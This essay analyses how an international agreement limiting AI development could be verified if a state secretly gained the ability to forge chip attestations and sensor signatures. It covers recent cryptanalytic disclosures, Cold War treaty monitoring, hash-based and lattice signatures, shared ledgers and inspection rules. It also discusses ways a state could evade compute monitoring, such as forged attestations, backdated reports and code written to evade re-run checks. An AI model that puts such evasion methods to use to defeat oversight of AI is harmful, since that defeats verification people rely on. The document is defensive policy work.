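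On 2 December, the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It said these discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber director and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

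Both statements can be true, because a discovery might be serious without yet being practical, or practical against only a few systems. Neither statement named the companies, the affected cryptography or the method, and neither described the findings as a quantum capability.

Readers interpreted the NSA's warning differently. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went well beyond what the agency had said. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The investor Nic Carter, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), suggested that either a laboratory had found a faster way to attack RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers, or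 the NSA was worried about Anthropic's lattice result. An American official, quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, said that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. That makes Carter's second explanation unlikely, but the only evidence against it is the statement of one unnamed official.

Some people took the warning as evidence. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called the warning "quite rare" and said it had surprised him. The NSA's detailed guidance was more reassuring. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agency told operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods that the government had never approved for those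 networks, but did not say that anyone had broken those methods. The agency also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change. An agency that knew of a fast way to factor large numbers would be unlikely to recommend RSA, unless it was protecting the secret. Someone already suspicious of the NSA can explain away almost any reassurance this way.

Markets reacted before anyone knew what the discoveries were. On 3 December bitcoin fell to about $52,000, nearly 13 per cent below its opening price the day before, according to International Business Times Australia's *Bitcoin Plunges to 28-Month Low Near $52,000*. QRL, a currency marketed as resistant to quantum computers, rose 53 per cent. The warning was probably not the only cause of bitcoin's fall, since one analyst blamed a strong dollar and high bond yields. The alarm grew when four wallets that had been inactive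 since about 2010 each moved 50 bitcoins. The coins went to newer addresses that keep their public keys hidden. Owners taking precautions would be expected to do this, but a thief might do the same.

By 4 December more reports had appeared, but nobody had publicly explained the findings. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the agency had made this request weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA. The NSA reportedly also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this. The same summary says that 2048-bit RSA had not been broken.

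The American government announced that the discoveries existed but withheld what they were. It had good reasons, since owners of vulnerable systems needed a warning and attackers could have used the details. But the NSA reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so a rival government could reasonably wonder whether the agency had learned a new way to break codes. There is no public evidence that it can use these findings to read a message or forge a signature.

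Suppose State A made a similar announcement, and State C's estimate of the chance that State A could derive private keys rose from 10 per cent to 30. With the other numbers unchanged, the credibility of an accusation from State A would fall from 69 per cent to 44. The effect would be the same whether State C suspected a quantum computer or a new method for ordinary computers. State B could not quickly remove the doubt, because the keys are built into its chips, and the NSA warned in its notice that some such hardware may need replacing.

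## Verification that survives a secret break

Arms controllers had reason to distrust data from a rival's territory long before anyone worried about quantum computers. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, spent years working on seismic stations meant to help police a ban on nuclear tests, and he assumed that both governments would cheat if they could.

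### Seismometers in concrete

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a plan under which each side would have put seismometers at the other's test sites. Engineers would fit the seismometers into a steel tube, lower it down a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Digging the tube out would shake the seismometers, which would record the attempt. Inspectors could also visit at random.

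The readings were harder to protect than the instruments. The host, where the station stood, might replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day. The monitor, who received the readings, might invent an explosion and accuse the host. Other governments would then have to decide whom to believe. In the hypothetical AI agreement, State A and State B each act as both host and monitor, and State C has to judge between them.

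The designers chose RSA signatures because a station would send about 100 million bits a day and the two sides had no third party they both trusted. But a host incriminated by its own station's data could claim that the official with the signing key had defected and forged the message. So the sealed package had to generate its own key after both sides had closed it, so that no official ever held the key. Each side would also distrust equipment built by the other. One proposal was that the builder supply several devices and let the other side take some apart.

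In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons announced a complete technical solution. It combines two or more authentication channels, and each party has to trust only the part it supplied. In a simple version, the host, the monitor and a neutral state would each put a signing unit in the hole, and a record would need all three signatures to count. Neither the host nor the monitor could imitate the other's unit, so the monitor could trust the records and the host would be safe from invented explosions. A judge could also rely on a record, because forging one would take all three parties, and the host would be unlikely to help forge evidence against itself. If the host leaked its own key to disown a record, the other two signatures would still be valid.

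The scheme assumes that no party can compute another's key. If the three units use RSA, State A can derive all three keys and forge the record alone. The scheme's logic would still work with signatures that a CRQC cannot break.

Replacing RSA could bring back an old problem, though, because signatures could again carry hidden information. During the Carter administration, the United States proposed shuffling 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a single bit to show whether it held a missile. Ten more bits would have been enough to identify the silo, and researchers in Simmons's field found that a signature could hide them. If a scheme uses a random number, the signer can try different numbers until chosen bits of the signature match the hidden message. Basic RSA prevents this by allowing only one valid signature per message. The post-quantum schemes allow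 many, so State A might reasonably worry that State B's sealed devices were hiding information in their signatures.

The network that monitors for nuclear tests also compares each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) lists this safeguard alongside alarmed vaults and data security. A large explosion shakes the ground in many countries, so forged recordings from one station would not match those from neighbouring stations. An AI training run sends no such signal abroad, and nearly all the evidence it leaves, in electricity use, network traffic and the memories of staff, is inside the host's own buildings.

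### Six layers without trustworthy signatures

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to use such evidence. They call the layers "largely independent" and think any one of them could verify compliance if fully built. But several layers may use the same kind of signature to send their results to State B, and a CRQC would then defeat all of those layers.

| Layer | If State A can forge signatures | Main cost | What could make it fail along with others |
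|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Fails as evidence about State A | New chips, if the old ones are insecure | Shared signature scheme or supplier |
| Network taps | Works if inspectors collect the data or the tap has new cryptography | Developing and fitting taps; the strongest need redesigned hardware beside the chip | Shared signature scheme |
| Power meters and other sensors | Works on the same conditions as taps | Sensors, and a trusted cluster to re-run samples of work | Shared signature scheme |
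| Whistleblowers | Works, but State A may read their messages | Low; protection for staff | Readable messages, loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Works | Low; access to staff | Loyal accomplices |
| National intelligence | Works, but State A may read some reports | Agencies that many states already have | Readable messages |

A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that analysts can compare it with the declared work. The copying is physical and needs no signature, but State B has to know that the data it receives came from the tap. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, the blogger nacicankaya proposes sending State B only hashes of the traffic, through optical parts that let the host see the hashes leave but not alter them. The security of this scheme depends on the optics and on who controls the cable, so a derived key would not help State A get around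 it.

The layers that rely on people have the opposite weakness. State A cannot forge an engineer, but it may be able to read what she writes to the inspectors over an ordinary connection. She should talk to them in person or use encryption that resists quantum attack. National intelligence also remains hard to show to State C, as Venona was hard to show to a jury.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the shared signature could weaken verification. Suppose each layer misses a particular violation 30 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all six layers miss it in 0.3^6 of cases, or about 1 in 1,400. If a CRQC disables the chip features, taps and sensors, the three remaining layers all miss it in 0.3^3 of cases, or about 1 in 37. A 10 per cent chance of a CRQC therefore raises the overall risk of a miss to about 1 in 300. State B could recover most of the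 lost protection without replacing any GPUs by using new cryptography for the taps and sensors. A CRQC would then disable only the chip features, and the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 1,100.

Verification that survives a secret break would first need working taps and sensors. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems with both, such as detecting code written to evade checks that re-run a workload, or estimating how much power a legitimate workload should draw. The verification layers that rely on people are closest to ready.

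Scher and Thiergart (2024) put more emphasis on physical access. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, they argue that inspections can often stand in for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. The alternative is to use chips that attest to their own location, but Scher and Thiergart see the chip's private key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can fake the location. Someone who derived the key by quantum codebreaking could do the same.

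One of their proposals holds up particularly well against a CRQC. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to everything outside, enough to send text to users but not to share the work of a large training run with other groups. An inspector could check the connections without seeing any code or trusting a signature. Someone would still have to monitor the connections, since State A could add a faster cable after the inspector left.

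Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful than Baker and colleagues about power readings. They think it would be difficult to tell what a chip is doing from its power use alone if a state wants to disguise it. The comparison that Baker and colleagues propose requires less detailed measurement because it uses only the total. Both reports expect most technical methods to need years of research, and in both, State B depends on access that State A may refuse to protect its secrets.

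### Signatures made from hashes

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so State B will want to keep some remote reports, and these need signatures that a CRQC cannot forge. Hash-based signatures are the easiest to understand. Suppose a sensor reports one bit, 0 for compliance or 1 for a violation. It picks two long random numbers, x₀ and x₁, and publishes their hashes. To report 0, it reveals x₀, and anyone can check that it matches the first published hash. To forge a 1, State A would have to find a number that matches the second hash, which is infeasible even with a CRQC.

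To sign a longer report the same way, the sensor hashes it to 384 bits and uses one pair of numbers for each bit. It reveals 384 numbers of 48 bytes each, so the signature takes about 18 kilobytes. The sensor must never use a pair twice, or a forger could combine the revealed numbers into a new signature. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardized in August 2024, is a more elaborate version that puts a vast number of such keys under one short public key. Its signatures take between 8 and 50 kilobytes, compared with 96 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature on P-384.

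Attestation already depends on hashes to identify firmware, so a hash-based signature would add no new mathematical assumption. Its size and slow signing hardly matter for a root key that signs a few times a year, but they matter more for a chip that reports every minute or a cheap power meter on a weak radio link. Preuß Mattsson, in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, warns that even ML-DSA is too large for some very constrained radio systems. He expects that banning elliptic curves there without a workable replacement would push people towards secret keys shared by a whole group, which would let any member imitate any other.

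### The lattice result of 30 November 2026

ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature scheme, signs faster than SLH-DSA, and its signatures take up 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes. Its security relies on the difficulty of finding certain short routes between points in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. To keep the keys small, its designers used structured lattices, in which an algebraic pattern generates much of the grid from a short list of numbers.

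An attacker might be able to exploit that pattern. Kyber's designers analysed the scheme, which became the encryption standard ML-KEM, as if the pattern were absent, because the best known attacks did not use it. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted their reasoning in June as part of a wider complaint that people were overlooking ways to attack ML-KEM.

Five months later, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does use the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 outside cryptographers, released its assessment the same day, since several members had had the results for two weeks. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm's running time for a fixed number of lattice components, each of size n, grows as

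n^(c log₂ n) = 2^(c (log₂ n)²)

where c is some constant. For an attack whose cost grows exponentially, doubling n doubles the exponent. In Anthropic's algorithm, going from n = 1,024 to n = 2,048 raises (log₂ n)² only from 100 to 121, so the exponent grows by 21 per cent. For large enough lattices, the new algorithm must therefore win.

ML-DSA is nowhere near large enough. It keeps n at 256 and gets stronger by adding components instead. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking its smallest version, which makes the new algorithm vastly slower than older attacks that are themselves impractical. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000 as a number of qubits, but CIRG's own figure is for operations.)

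Anthropic reported no better classical attack on mainstream lattice schemes and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the company still ranks ML-DSA among the strongest public-key schemes, but the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. CIRG expects the attack to be improved soon, but says it is unclear whether the improvements will ever apply to the real standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the schemes in use now. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. These assessments do not cover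 the undisclosed discoveries whose existence the NSA announced two days later.

There had already been two other scares about lattice cryptography. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, claimed a fast quantum attack on lattice problems, and experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a weakness in HAWK, a lattice signature that NIST was considering. CyberScoop reported that the weakness halved HAWK's effective key strength. The newsletter writer qtonicquantum, in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, says HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the public disclosure, although they had known about the weakness since June. Researchers had been free to attack HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review.

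None of these episodes broke a standard, and cryptographers come to trust a scheme through public scrutiny. But a web browser can switch schemes in an update, while a chip maker that fuses only ML-DSA into a GPU relies on it for ten years or more. CIRG recommends systems that can change schemes quickly and hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. The verifier must reject a report unless both parts of its hybrid signature are valid. If each scheme had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing during the chip's life, the chance that both failed would be 1 in 2,500.

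For a treaty, ML-DSA would be better paired with SLH-DSA than with an elliptic-curve scheme. Anthropic's attack needs a quantum computer and far more computation than breaking an elliptic curve does, so if State A ever improved the attack enough to forge ML-DSA signatures, it could certainly forge elliptic-curve ones too. The elliptic-curve pairing, which some products use, protects against a lattice weakness that ordinary computers can exploit, but not against this attack.

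### Secrets delivered by hand

State B could also avoid public keys by sharing a secret number with each chip. The chip hashes the secret together with its report and sends the result, called a tag, with the report. State B repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. A CRQC does not help State A forge a tag, provided someone delivered the secret by hand and State A cannot extract it from the chip.

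But State B could have calculated the tag itself, so the tag proves nothing to State C. This is presumably why *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another Sandia paper, recommends public-key methods when many states monitor together. An arms-control device described in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* uses both kinds of key. The "Red Box" checks that readings come from genuine sensors, signs them and passes them to the host, which can black out sensitive parts before the monitor sees the rest.

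A named third party, State C, could share its own secret with each chip. Each report would then carry one tag for State B and another for State C, and neither state could forge the other's tag. State C could check the report without public-key cryptography, much as in Simmons's scheme. But the parties would have to choose State C before the dispute, and State C could not prove to anyone else that the report was authentic. If 20 states each shared a separate secret with each of 100,000 chips, they would have 2 million secrets to guard, and whoever loaded the secrets into the chips could have kept copies.

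### One hash in five ledgers

Better signatures don't protect old reports, which State A can still forge and backdate. A daily hash of the reports can establish their dates, and several governments, including State A's, should hold copies of each hash.

Suppose State B collects an hourly report from each of 100,000 chips, or 2.4 million reports a day. It hashes each report, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one 96-character hash remains for the whole day, after 22 rounds. State A, State B, State C and two other governments each record that hash in a ledger. If a dispute arises years later, State B shows State C the disputed report and the 22 neighbouring hashes needed to repeat the calculation, about a kilobyte in all. If the result matches the ledgers, the report existed on that day. The other reports stay private, as long as each contains a random number that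 prevents anyone from testing guesses about its contents.

Five ledgers are safer than one because a single keeper might lose or alter its copy. The Sandia review *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) raised a similar concern, that the test-ban network's central data centre could be a single point of failure. To backdate a report, State A would have to change the ledgers in most of the other capitals as well as its own. The ledgers do not need signatures, since delegates could read the hashes aloud at a monthly meeting.

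State B might try to cheat by lodging an innocent and an incriminating version of the same report and later producing whichever suited it. The agreement can prevent this by giving each chip and hour one fixed place in the calculation. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes devices that also number their messages in order, which makes gaps and duplicates obvious. No ledger can show whether a report was true when State B lodged it, and a forgery lodged on the day State A made it would get a valid date.

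Lodging hashes is still the easiest precaution, and it needs no new chips. State B could hash its whole existing archive in an afternoon.

### Inspections, new keys and a duty to confess

An agreement could require any state that disowns a signature to admit inspectors within, say, 48 hours. If it refused, the other parties would treat the signature as genuine. A guilty state could then no longer dismiss a real report as a forgery without consequence. The inspectors could find the chip, send it a challenge directly and compare the report with local logs and power records. They could not tell from the chip what firmware it had run the month before, so they would rely more on the records than on the chip.

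State A could abuse this rule. If it wanted to see inside one of State B's secret data centres, it could forge an incriminating report from a chip there, and State B's denial would trigger an inspection. The agreement would need a limit on such inspections, and neutral inspectors who report only whether the accusation is true. Limits are hard to negotiate. In the early 1960s the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a full test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests. The later treaty banning all tests provides for on-site inspection of suspicious events, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that it is not on track to enter into force.

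Forgery would be easy to prohibit. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the parties to Cold War treaties promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it, but kept the right to block unrelated spying. A similar clause would cover forged attestations, but probably not reading State B's diplomatic messages, which governments treat as ordinary espionage.

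The agreement should also set a date after which elliptic-curve signatures are no longer accepted. American agencies have such dates for their own systems. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the most important systems must change how they agree on encryption keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign by the end of 2031, with the rest following by 2035. If State B kept to the same timetable, State A would have at least a year in which it could no longer read State B's new messages but could still forge signatures.

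State B must not accept a new key just because the old key signed it, since State A could have derived the old key and used it to sign a new key of its own. An inspector has to visit each device to record its new public key. At five minutes a chip, 20 inspectors working eight-hour days would need about 52 days to get through 100,000 chips. This is tedious but affordable, and the inspectors could check serial numbers at the same time.

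A state that secretly achieved a practical break in the agreed cryptography would ignore a duty to disclose it. Disclosure would end State A's access to State B's messages, and nobody could easily catch State A if it kept quiet. War on the Rocks describes a similar difficulty with monitoring AI itself. Rivals may agree to warn each other if neither expects a small lead to last, but a state that expects a lasting advantage has no reason to take part. A CRQC lead probably would not last for ever, but it could be valuable enough while it lasted for a state to keep it secret.

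The duty might still apply to companies and universities, and it could give an engineer in State A legal grounds to speak up. Anthropic showed its lattice results to outside cryptographers and the American government before publishing them. Under a treaty, State B would want to know why one government had seen them early. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, considers CIRG's statement the important part of that episode and wishes commentators had waited for it. An agreement could appoint a similar panel, with members from both sides, to assess claimed breaks before governments repudiate reports. But if the holder of a break told nobody, only the fixed date for retiring old keys would protect State B.

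### What the chips in the racks cannot change

A firmware update might enable a GPU already in use to make post-quantum signatures, but it could not change an identity fused into the hardware. If the chip calculated its new key from the old private key, State A could do the same calculation. The chip could instead generate a new key from fresh random numbers, and an inspector could record its public half. But the chip would need secure storage that kept the private half when the power was off, and the manufacturer could not add that storage after the chip was made.

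A similar problem affects the public key that a chip uses to check its own firmware. If that key is an RSA or elliptic-curve key fixed in the hardware, State A can sign altered firmware, and the chip will accept it as the manufacturer's for as long as the chip is in use.

Baker and colleagues suggest that devices outside the chip could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one such device in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. A sealed unit with post-quantum keys could report the traffic and power of the server beside it. State B would then check the GPU's own attestation against those readings. The seals would have to keep the GPU and the unit together, because the unit's keys would identify only the unit.

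The alternative is to replace the GPUs. At $30,000 each, 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion. The old ones could still train AI models, so inspectors would have to watch them being destroyed.
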